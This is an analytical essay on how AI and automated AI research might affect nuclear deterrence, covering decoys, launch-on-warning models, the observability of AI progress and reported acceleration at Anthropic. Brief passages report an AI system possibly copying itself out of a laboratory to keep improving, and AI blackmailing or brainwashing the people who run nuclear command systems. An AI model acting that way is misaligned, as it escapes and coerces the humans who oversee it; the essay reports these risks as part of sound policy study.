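Lalwani and Winter-Levy mostly discuss how AI could help a state find a rival's retaliatory forces. Edward Geist's *Deterrence under uncertainty* (2023) gives more attention to how it could help a state hide its own. Geist, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues that AI could greatly affect strategic stability even if these forces stay safe.

The 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's main example, also persuaded many American officers that they would soon be able to see the whole battlefield. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that, in the first quarter of the 21st century, it would be possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the earth's surface (cited in Lin 2025, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Geist's book). That period is over, and Russia and China still rely on mobile launchers.

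Geist thinks such predictions fail for reasons that better computers will not remove. One is that the data are unreliable, because sensors break and enemies plant false reports. An analyst needs some theory of which reports to ignore, and collecting more equally unreliable reports cannot provide it. In a 2023 radio interview, KBIA's *A new book asks if AI can cause the kinds of nuclear disasters...*, Geist said that buying a bigger computer cannot make up for knowledge you don't have.

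His other reason comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Suppose sensors detect 100 vehicles, each of which is either a launcher or a decoy. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to check them all, and ten more vehicles would increase that to about 41 million years.

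A problem with a large number of possibilities can still be solvable. If the computer can judge each vehicle separately, it has only 100 judgements to make. The problem gets harder when evidence about one vehicle changes the meaning of evidence about others, as it may when several sensors see different parts of a moving convoy. Lin adds that Geist's result applies to the worst case, and that real battlefields may be easier. Approximate answers may also take far less computing than perfect ones.

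Fearon reads Geist as claiming that the data analysis needed for a disarming strike is theoretically impossible, no matter how good the AI is. Winter-Levy says he doesn't know if he would go that far. Lin's caveats suggest that Winter-Levy is right to hesitate, but an approximate answer is unusually unhelpful to an attacker trying to destroy every weapon.

Decoys can keep part of a second-strike force alive even when an attacker has accurate AI. If a state hides 100 launchers among 900 convincing decoys, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has to hit all 1,000 vehicles to be sure of destroying every launcher. With an AI system that classifies each vehicle correctly 95% of the time, the attacker would on average identify 95 of the launchers and mistake 45 decoys for launchers. It could then destroy 95 launchers by hitting 140 targets instead of 1,000. But five launchers would survive among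 the 860 vehicles it spared, so the strike would not disarm the state.

The defender could use AI to improve the deception. Karadeniz (2025), in a review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes Geist's idea of "fog-of-war machines", systems that mislead an enemy by combining methods such as faked images, false signals and radar deception. The defender also starts out knowing more than the attacker. As Lin explains, it can simulate attacks on its own forces to see which countermeasures work, while the attacker has to guess what those countermeasures will be. This advantage is smaller if the attacker has a new kind of sensor, since the defender cannot simulate a sensor it does not know about.

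Deception can help an attacker too. Geist said in an interview that a country might win a nuclear war if the other side let it, for example because a president mistook a real attack for a false alarm and waited too long to retaliate. AI that is good at producing false signals might also be good at causing that mistake. Submarines already at sea could still retaliate once the mistake became obvious.

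### Disagreement among the 2025 authors

Fearon's chapter argues more directly than any other part of the 2025 volume that advanced AI will not change the nuclear balance. He complains that debates about AI can turn into a game in which one player keeps inventing new powers for AI. If AI could break into a nuclear command system, the defender could disconnect the system from outside networks. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could then brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems by then.

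Even if missile defence became perfect, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. He concludes that AI is "not likely" to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike if the target has arranged its forces well. But he accepts that AI could reduce the damage an attacker should expect from retaliation, and that the target's efforts to restore its position could be dangerous.

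In the same volume, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do, whether or not they are correct. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its deterrent. Both arguments concern states' confidence in their second-strike forces, so they could hold even if Fearon, who writes mainly about the forces themselves, is right about the weapons.

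Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about the dangers of an AI race. Brundage thinks that racing is dangerous in itself because competitors neglect safety and security. He expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Kreps worries more about a long period in which nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer.

### Whether there would be time to adapt

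Speed is also the main difficulty for every argument that the forces will survive. Decoys, isolated networks and new delivery systems work only if the defender has them when the attack comes, and Pimpale expects an attacker with a large enough lead in AI to outpace these defenses.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept much of this. For Winter-Levy, the critical question is whether AI progress becomes a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, those states go through periods of vulnerability. That could happen because AI improves from below human level to far above it within months, or merely because a bureaucracy is slow. Lalwani says that very rapid progress "could really change the calculus" on deterrence, and that governments should take the possibility seriously even if they consider it unlikely.

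They reply that the attacker would be slow as well. It would have to test the new technology, rewrite its military plans and persuade its leaders to gamble on a brand-new method. Fearon adds that a brilliant weapon design still needs factories, production lines and trained people. Large projects such as filling the ocean with sensors or building a vast missile defence would also be visible, giving the rival time to respond. The rival would not always need equally good AI, since it could start with cheap measures such as moving its launchers more often.

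This reply is good where the attacker needs new hardware, but much weaker where software alone would be enough. Winter-Levy himself notes that if the United States suddenly got better at analysing data it already collects, its adversaries might not notice and would then have no reason to change anything. Mobile launchers look more exposed to such a surprise than submarines, because satellites already photograph the land, while finding a quiet submarine would probably require new sensors. Pakistan, which has no ballistic-missile submarines, would therefore have less protection than Russia or the United States.

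## The case that doubt alone is dangerous

An attacker who cannot be sure of destroying a rival's second-strike forces has good reason not to try, but the rival cannot be sure that an attack would fail. Even a mistaken belief that its forces are vulnerable may lead the rival to prepare to launch them faster, build more of them or, in a bad enough crisis, fire first.

### A threat that only has to look real

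Geist worked on this problem with Andrew Lohn five years before his book on deception appeared. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn 2018) draws on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017 to consider how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040.

The first workshop had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. They worked through scenarios, such as one in which China matches the American and Russian arsenals, and looked for uses of AI that nuclear states might want. The second had 19, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear-weapon experts from the national laboratories. The third had 15, including some from the US Army, the Pentagon and the State Department. They were asked how they would deal with the problems the earlier groups had found.

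Participants in the second workshop disagreed about whether AI could find a rival's retaliatory forces. A group of mostly nuclear specialists thought it could. Another group included an expert on generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot recognise. That group thought machine-learning systems would remain easy to fool, so states could exploit this weakness to hide their launchers.

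Geist and Lohn argue that the danger exists whichever group was right. Even if AI only modestly improved a state's ability to combine data on where enemy missiles are, they say, the enemy might feel much less secure. They suggest that a capability that nearly works "might be even more dangerous than one that already works".

A RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers shows that the fear of such an attack could be much greater than the threat. Even an attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is has to allow for its movement while the weapon is in flight. With a flight time of ten minutes, the attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, or five of the smaller ones, to cover the area that one launcher could reach. Attacking 100 launchers would therefore take between 300 and 500 warheads. Cruise missiles fired from nearby could cover the same area with one or two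 warheads per launcher, but the attacker would have to move them close to the target first.

The threatened state may not be the technology's intended target. According to Geist and Lohn, the United States wants to be able to track the mobile launchers of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China fear that the same technology could later work against their own, better protected forces.

The workshops are evidence of what some specialists believed in 2017, but much weaker evidence of how governments would behave. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues. Still, the argument has the advantage of assuming little about technology. Geist and Lohn concentrate on AI that is impressive but fallible, and set superintelligence aside because it would change far more than nuclear strategy. Automated AI research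 would make the problem worse if it let a rival improve its AI quickly without others seeing.

### Beliefs about a state's own AI

A government can also misjudge the AI that it uses itself. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on autonomous systems and nuclear stability, later served as a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes three stages in how beliefs about a technology can follow its real performance:

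- **Overconfidence.** People think that the technology works better than it does, and stop checking it.
- **Trust gap.** Disappointment or accidents make people wary, and they go on distrusting the technology after it has improved. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading ones had matured.
- **Calibration.** With experience, expectations come to match performance.

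Overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for nuclear forces. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people carried out a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events that it failed to flag and followed its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

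A better warning system could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces one false alarm every ten years and its operators catch 99% of them. The yearly chance that a false alarm gets past them is 0.1%. A new system halves the number of false alarms, but its operators trust it more and catch only 95%, so the yearly chance rises to 0.25%.

Participants in the RAND workshops also expected the risk to be greatest just after AI made something new possible. If errors become rarer with experience, automated research could cause problems by replacing each system before its users had learned its limits. Bracken (2026) says in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that the performance of new military technology is highly uncertain at first, and that rivals soon copy or counter it. Faster research would make these periods of uncertainty more frequent.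 Horowitz points out that rapid progress could also help by making unreliable algorithms reliable sooner.

Horowitz thinks the risk a state accepts from automation will depend largely on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A government that is sure it could retaliate gains little from a system that reacts a few minutes faster, so it has little reason to accept an unreliable one. Automation may be much more attractive to a government that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war. Horowitz suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted than states with safer forces.

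Fear of a rival's AI could push a government to rely on its own AI before the technology is ready. That fear could also make agreements harder to reach, since Horowitz expects insecure states to be less willing to promise human control over nuclear launches.

The connection is plausible, but Horowitz says it is too early to make even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect strategic stability. His main example is Russia's interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers. He links this interest to Russia's conventional inferiority to the United States, which is a different worry from losing the ability to retaliate. He also argues that caution might prevail because armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to use nuclear weapons.

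### Why AI research is harder to observe than a nuclear test

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters designed to catch radioactive debris. The filters picked up traces of the first Soviet atomic bomb, which had been tested five days earlier. More flights and several laboratories confirmed the finding, and President Truman announced it on 23 September.

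Iskander Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, contrasts this episode with the development of superintelligence. Air sampling cannot reveal that a rival has deployed such a system. Rehman doubts that either the United States or China would have good enough intelligence to tell when the other's AI had begun a cycle of self-improvement. Officials may also be slow to recognize what has happened. Some senior American officials refused to accept that the Soviet Union had the bomb even after they saw the air samples.

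The history of the bomb suggests that a weapons test can be easier to detect than the research that leads to it. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents, recounts that American intelligence had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. One CIA office repeated that estimate after the Soviet test had taken place, three days before Truman announced it. The United States detected the explosion within days, but it had expected the research to take almost four years longer. AI research may never produce an event that is as easy to detect.

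False alarms were also easier to deal with in 1949. The traces from the test set off the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111. Analysts could investigate an alert by collecting more samples, but a government with a worrying report about a foreign AI laboratory may have nothing comparable to collect.

Satellites can photograph data centres, and trade records may reveal purchases of chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why such evidence is a poor guide to progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a rush towards superintelligence. It could also miss a large advance, since a better algorithm could produce one without any new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised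 American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. DeepSeek released that model, but a state would presumably try harder to hide a military one.

Governments can learn something about each other's AI research. Many Chinese companies publish their models, and AI Frontiers describes security at American laboratories as "shockingly lax", so Beijing may know a good deal about American research. But a government that knew how capable a rival's AI was would still need to find out whether the rival's navy had used it to develop a working sensor or cyber weapon, and whether it had enough of them to matter.

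This uncertainty also affects Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which requires states to notice a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI risk institute MIRI, objects that MAIM's red lines are unclear and that states could not monitor them.

### Why a denial would not reassure

A state with no secret means of disarming its rival might want to prove that it has none. The easiest step would be to say so, but a state that had such means would say the same. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival can disable its launch network. If the rival would deny this whether or not it was true, the denial is not evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%.

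Evidence that a military system contains no dangerous capability would have to come from inspection or disclosure, and either could help a rival. An inspector who could confirm the absence would also learn a lot about the system. Horowitz warns that even modest confidence-building measures might reveal what a state can do or help its competitors make their own AI more reliable.

The difficulty is worst for cyber weapons. Lindsay and Gartzke, in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, observe that states can advertise nuclear weapons to deter attack, but usually have to hide cyber capabilities, because a target that learns of a weakness can repair it. A rival therefore cannot tell from a state's silence whether that state has such a weapon in reserve.

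A state's silence can be more informative about other weapons. Green and Long find in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to reveal a secret capability when they doubt that the adversary could counter it. By that reasoning, a state with a submarine detector that nobody could evade might well reveal it for political advantage. If no state has done so, that is weak evidence that none has such a detector.

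A state might also hint that it could carry out a disarming strike even if it could not. Geist and Lohn note that a government can win concessions in a crisis if its opponent merely suspects it has this ability. Rehman advises American officials to be careful with grand claims about AI superweapons, since their rivals may believe them.

Monitoring weapons hardware could limit some of these fears. Because an efficient attack on mobile launchers needs weapons close by, Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons a certain distance away. A government could check compliance without knowing anything about its rival's algorithms. Such agreements would do little to reassure a government worried about a hidden flaw in its own command software.

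### How doubt could change a launch policy

A simple model shows how a belief could be enough to change a state's nuclear policy. A government is deciding whether to adopt launch on warning. The policy protects its ability to retaliate if a real attack would otherwise disarm it, but a false alarm could now start a nuclear war. The government adopts the policy if

s · q · V > f · C

where:

- s is the yearly chance of an attack;
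- q is the chance, as the government sees it, that an attack would disarm it;
- V is the value of keeping the ability to retaliate;
- f is the yearly chance of a mistaken launch under the new policy;
- C is the cost of a mistaken launch.

The left side is the expected yearly benefit of launch on warning, and the right side is its expected yearly harm. The government should switch to launch on warning once q exceeds fC/(sV).

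As an example with invented numbers, let s be 0.1%, f be 0.01% and C be 5V. The government then switches to launch on warning when q passes 0.5. Suppose q starts at 0.3. The expected benefit of switching is 0.0003V and the expected loss is 0.0005V, so the government keeps its existing policy. Then it learns that its rival has automated AI research and started a large secret military programme, and it raises q to 0.6. The expected benefit rises to 0.0006V, so it adopts launch on warning, even though its submarines and launchers are as safe as before.

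If the programme has produced nothing useful, the government has accepted a 0.01% yearly chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake and gained no protection. Over 50 years that adds up to about 0.5%. If the rival adopts the same policy in response, with the same error rate, the chance that at least one of them launches by mistake over the same period is about 1%.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as the table shows.

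| Assumption | s | f | C | Switch comes at q = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.1% | 0.01% | 5V | 0.5 |
| Attack seems five times as likely | 0.5% | 0.01% | 5V | 0.1 |
| Government thinks AI has halved the risk of a mistaken launch | 0.1% | 0.005% | 5V | 0.25 |
| A mistaken launch seems four times as costly | 0.1% | 0.01% | 20V | Never, since q would have to be 2 |

A doubt that a government can ignore in peacetime might therefore matter in a crisis, when an attack seems more likely. But officers may also be more willing to believe a false alarm then. If s and f both rise fivefold, the threshold returns to 0.5.

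The third case adds the overconfidence that Horowitz describes. A government that wrongly believes its new warning system has halved f will adopt launch on warning when q reaches 0.25, although by its own values it should wait until q reaches 0.5. Overestimating the rival's AI raises q, and overestimating its own lowers the threshold, so both errors make launch on warning more likely.

A government that fears a weakness common to all its launchers gains little by building more of the same kind. Launch on warning may look more attractive because the government doesn't need to know what the weakness is. But if the weakness is in the warning or command system, the missiles may never receive the order to launch, and the policy would provide little benefit while remaining just as dangerous.

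The model also leaves out safer choices. A worried government could send more submarines to sea or disperse its mobile launchers, and would probably try those measures before accepting a greater chance of accidental war. A q of 0.5 is also very pessimistic for a state with several submarines on patrol, though it is more plausible for a state such as Pakistan, which has no ballistic-missile submarines.

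### Whether governments can live with the doubt

Nuclear governments have tolerated similar doubts for decades. No government has ever known everything about its rivals' codebreakers or submarine hunters, and the Soviet Union did not start a nuclear war when the US Navy was following its submarines. On this view, a secret AI programme is another such doubt, and governments will worry about it without doing anything drastic.

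Rehman expects AI to improve deception as well as detection, leaving both sides less sure of the nuclear balance. That doubt could lead to arms racing and more aggressive spying, but it could also weaken the incentive to strike first, since an attacker would be less sure of what it was attacking.

One reply is that governments have acted on their doubts. Geist and Lohn report that Russia once planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but later invested in a new large silo-based missile, the Sarmat. They infer that fear for its mobile missiles led Russia to depend more on launching during an attack, which increases the danger of an accident. The fears they describe were about American weapons in general. Still, if they are right, doubt made Russia's forces more dangerous without causing a war.

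The absence of nuclear war is also weaker evidence than it seems. Two or more states have had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and none has attacked another with them. If the risk had been constant and independent each year, that record would rule out a yearly risk above about 4% with 95% confidence. It could not distinguish a risk of 0.01% from one of 1%, though a change from one to the other would matter enormously.

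Automated research might also make doubts harder to settle. A government that hears of a new foreign sensor can test its submarines against a copy or look for the satellites that carry it, but one that knows only that its rival's AI is improving quickly has no particular weapon to study. Its doubts may therefore last longer than earlier ones did. Whether they would change nuclear policy depends on how much governments already fear an attack and whether they have safer ways to respond.

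## Whether a rival would acquire automated AI research and a large lead

AI now does much of the work of AI research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, but people still direct it. Anthropic's figures are a rough guide to how soon a state might automate the work, but a much weaker one to whether other states would fall behind, which depends on how the capability spreads and who has the chips to use it.

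### How much of the research AI already does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the company reviewed Slack messages and other internal records and graded the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). In August Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February.

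Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that Claude leads a task when it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did at least large parts of the work on more than 90% of the research, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so Claude was in effect rating its own work. The index also measures who does the research rather than how fast it advances, so if Claude leads the easiest quarter of the tasks, progress may be barely faster than before. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that most of the other data come from benchmark tests, which may not reflect work in real laboratories. They would prefer to track measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

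Anthropic said the same month that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published a higher estimate in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

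METR's estimate of the acceleration is very uncertain, with an overall range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

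There are reasons to discount the figure. The benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected that a staff survey provided little information, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

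Even if the employees were right, the company would speed up much less. If half the work goes 12 times faster and the other half doesn't change, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, so the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a clear example at Anthropic, where Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

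### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

A leader that merely works twice as fast is a smaller problem for its rivals than one whose progress keeps accelerating. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what it would take for AI progress to go on accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition is

r · x · c > 1

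where:

- r is the percentage growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms for each 1% growth in research effort;
- x is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks;
- c is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and c to be about 6.5. So x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. They estimate x at about 9% by dividing the natural logarithm of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey by the 16 points that Claude's score has risen since early 2025 (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09).

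On these numbers, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is probably exaggerated, which would make x even lower, but they also expect x to be rising. They stress that nearly every input is uncertain.

Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would take a productivity gain of more than elevenfold. Employees reported a twelvefold gain in October, but the polls are poor evidence, and the newest internal models have presumably gained more than 16 points, which would require a larger productivity gain. The doubling of pace that METR reported is also inconclusive, because it happened while Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

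Zvi Mowshowitz is much more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He says a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human help, less than a year away. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Karnofsky's tripwire uses similar wording, and whether a doubling counts as dramatic is partly subjective.

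METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could stall. AI may speed up one part of model training until another part becomes the bottleneck, or improvements may reach a ceiling. If software already gets half the possible performance out of a chip, for example, further research can at most double it. The result would be a "growth spurt", after which the leader slows down and others have a chance to catch up.

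### Routes to the capability

A rival could develop automated research itself, but there is much less public evidence about Chinese laboratories than about Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies use most of their research computing power for experiments and only a small part for the final training of models, as OpenAI does. This suggests that they work similarly, but it doesn't measure how much of the research AI does. Anthropic says that any leading developer could use its own records to reproduce Anthropic's index.

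Chinese researchers have at least thought about the possibility of automated AI research. People at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a set of safeguards and draws on a workshop of 20 experts from several countries.

A rival could also download a model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run the model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in July that the lag was four to seven months, but it looked only at cyber tasks.

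If a four-month lag held, a free equivalent of August's best public model would appear around December. It would still be weaker than the models Anthropic uses internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. A four-month lag behind public models may therefore be a considerably longer lag behind the leader's internal ones. But Chinese companies may also have better models than the ones they publish.

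A developer can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, which costs far less than working everything out from scratch. This requires access to the stronger model, so rivals can't copy a company's best system this way if the company keeps it for internal research. The answers may also leave out much of what a research laboratory knows, such as which experiments failed.

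A rival could steal a model that the leader had decided not to release. Clymer and colleagues note that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without first assembling a talented research staff. They think that stopping the most capable attackers would take years of work and security far beyond current practice at leading laboratories. They also consider whether an AI system might copy itself out of the laboratory and continue to improve. That would spread the capability without giving it to any particular state.

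Ideas are easier to steal than weights because an employee can carry them out in his head. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this as one reason for the redactions in METR's report. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining exactly what drove the speedup would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

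### Why a copy of the weights is not enough

If a rival obtained Claude's weights, running one copy would give it the equivalent of one very good researcher. To match a research department, it would have to run many copies at once, and each copy needs computing power. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform.

The agents also need computing power to run experiments. An AI researcher who proposes a change to a training method has to train a model to see if the change helps. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments. A state with the weights but few chips could generate many ideas but test hardly any of them.

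By a rough calculation, a rival with equally good staff but a tenth of the leader's computing power would have about 22% of the leader's research effort. Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, AI agents and experiments, each weighted by its share of spending. The calculation gives both countries the same weights, with a third for people, which is close to an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite, and two-thirds for computing power. The rival's effort as a fraction of the leader's is then 0.1^(2/3), or about 0.22.

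Even 22% may be too high, because the formula assumes that people can partly make up for missing computers. If they can't, the rival's effort would be closer to 10%. Cunningham and colleagues say that an attempt to measure how far one can replace the other was inconclusive.

A shortage of computing power may also reduce the value of better algorithms. One study found that algorithmic progress made the main stage of training about 2.5 times more efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. Over two years, those gains compound to about 6.3 times and 2.3 times. A rival that stole every new algorithm but could train only small models would therefore benefit much less than one that could train the largest.

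The advantage could also grow. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so a state that got no new chips would see its share fall by more than two-thirds within a year. This is a more serious problem for China than for the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. It would be worse for Pakistan or North Korea, which have neither large AI companies nor a large chip industry.

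Even so, the earlier example of DeepSeek suggests that chip counts alone don't reliably predict a rival's progress in AI. A shortage of chips might push a rival to find more efficient methods. The rival also might not need to keep up in AI research to protect its missiles. It could use a borrowed model to design better decoys or look for flaws in its own command software, which would take far fewer chips than building the next generation of AI.

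### The arithmetic of a lag

Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability every D months, and its rival reached today's level L months after the leader did. The capability gap between them is

2^(L/D)

With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16.

| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
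|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 | 128 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |

The left-hand column is closest to the present. METR's time horizon, a common measure of AI capability, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the horizon's doubling time at about three and a half months for models released since 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag corresponds to a 2.2-fold difference in time horizon. Nobody has observed a sustained doubling time of one month.

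A faster leader may also lengthen the lag, which the table leaves out. Suppose the rival starts four months behind and both sides are doubling every four months. The leader then automates more of its research and begins doubling every two months, while the rival's pace stays the same. A year later the leader has doubled six times and the rival three times. The gap has grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16, and the lag from four months to eight. A lead therefore becomes large only if one side accelerates well before the other.

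None of these figures measures military power. A 16-fold gap in time horizon means that one state's AI can complete tasks 16 times as long, mostly in programming, not that the state can detect submarines at 16 times the range. The gap might matter enormously if finding a flaw in a rival's launch network takes the equivalent of three weeks' skilled work and the rival's AI can defend only against attacks that take a day. It might make no difference to detecting submarines if the obstacle is the way sound travels through seawater.

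Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress is more likely to come first in "narrow" capabilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer. A state could then have a huge lead on benchmarks but only a modest one in fields where answers are harder to check, including most naval work.

### Whether spread makes the danger greater or smaller

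A disarming strike requires a large lead in AI, because an attacker with slightly better AI can hardly expect to find every submarine and launcher. The routes described above tend to narrow such leads. Anyone who fears that automated research will spread quickly and also let one state disarm another has to explain how both could happen.

Some nuclear-armed states could acquire automated AI research while others do not. Suppose that k of the nine have the capability and enough chips to use it, that these k states are equal to one another, and that each has a large lead over the rest. Then there are k(9 − k) pairs in which one state has a large lead over the other. There are 8 such pairs with one leader, 14 with two, 18 with three, and a maximum of 20 with four or five. The number then falls, reaching zero only when all nine states have the capability.

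The count of unequal pairs treats every pair alike, though Britain has little to fear from the United States. If China matched the United States, the gap would close between the two states whose rivalry worries most writers on this subject, but India would have more reason to fear China. Whether the world would be safer overall depends on which of those conflicts is more likely to turn nuclear. Still, few states have many chips, so over the next few years automated AI research would probably spread from one leader to two or three, and in that range each new leader adds to the number of unequal pairs.

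The lead could also change hands. A rival that is behind by a factor of 2, but doubles every three months while the leader doubles every four, would draw level after a year and be ahead by a factor of 2 after two years. A rival might grow this much faster if it could build power stations and data centres more quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Either state might then expect any lead to be temporary. A factor of 2 is probably far too small for a disarming strike, but if the gaps were larger, the state in front would have a reason to use its advantage before losing it.

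If a rival stole the leader's best weights, the gap would disappear that day, but it might soon return. If the leader kept doubling every two months and the rival, with fewer chips, every four, the leader would be ahead by a factor of 2 after four months and 8 after a year. To keep up, the rival would have to keep stealing or find more chips. The leader would probably hide its work more carefully after learning that its secrets were not safe.

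Secrecy slows the spread, but it also prevents other governments from seeing how large the lead is. The 1.7-fold acceleration that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model rose to 1.9 when METR added newer, unreleased models. The correction is small, but Mowshowitz argues that it changes the interpretation, because the public models alone were consistent with progress having jumped once and then returned to its old pace. A foreign government without METR's access would have had to guess. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology on its July 2025 expert workshop, gives as its first conclusion that increasingly automated AI research could be a source of "major strategic surprise", though the experts disagreed about how likely that was.

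The spread of automated AI research is most likely to reduce the danger if the threatened state gets it early, along with enough chips to use it. That state could then test its own forces against the methods an attacker might use and fix the weaknesses it found. Clymer and colleagues accept that spread may strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating in a few hands, but they advise caution until society has shown that it can withstand catastrophic attacks. They are mainly concerned about criminals, reckless developers and AI systems out of control. A nuclear state worried about being disarmed might reasonably weigh the risks differently, because never getting the capability could be the greater danger for it.

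## How automated research would become deployed weapons

A lead in AI threatens a rival's missiles only once a state has turned it into working equipment. Radar satellites illustrate how long that can take. The attacker Pimpale describes would need a large constellation of them to look for submarines and mobile launchers, and the US Space Force is developing satellites that track moving vehicles and aircraft. Those satellites are not meant to find submarines, but a constellation designed for that purpose would have to go through the same stages of development.

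### From a design to a working constellation

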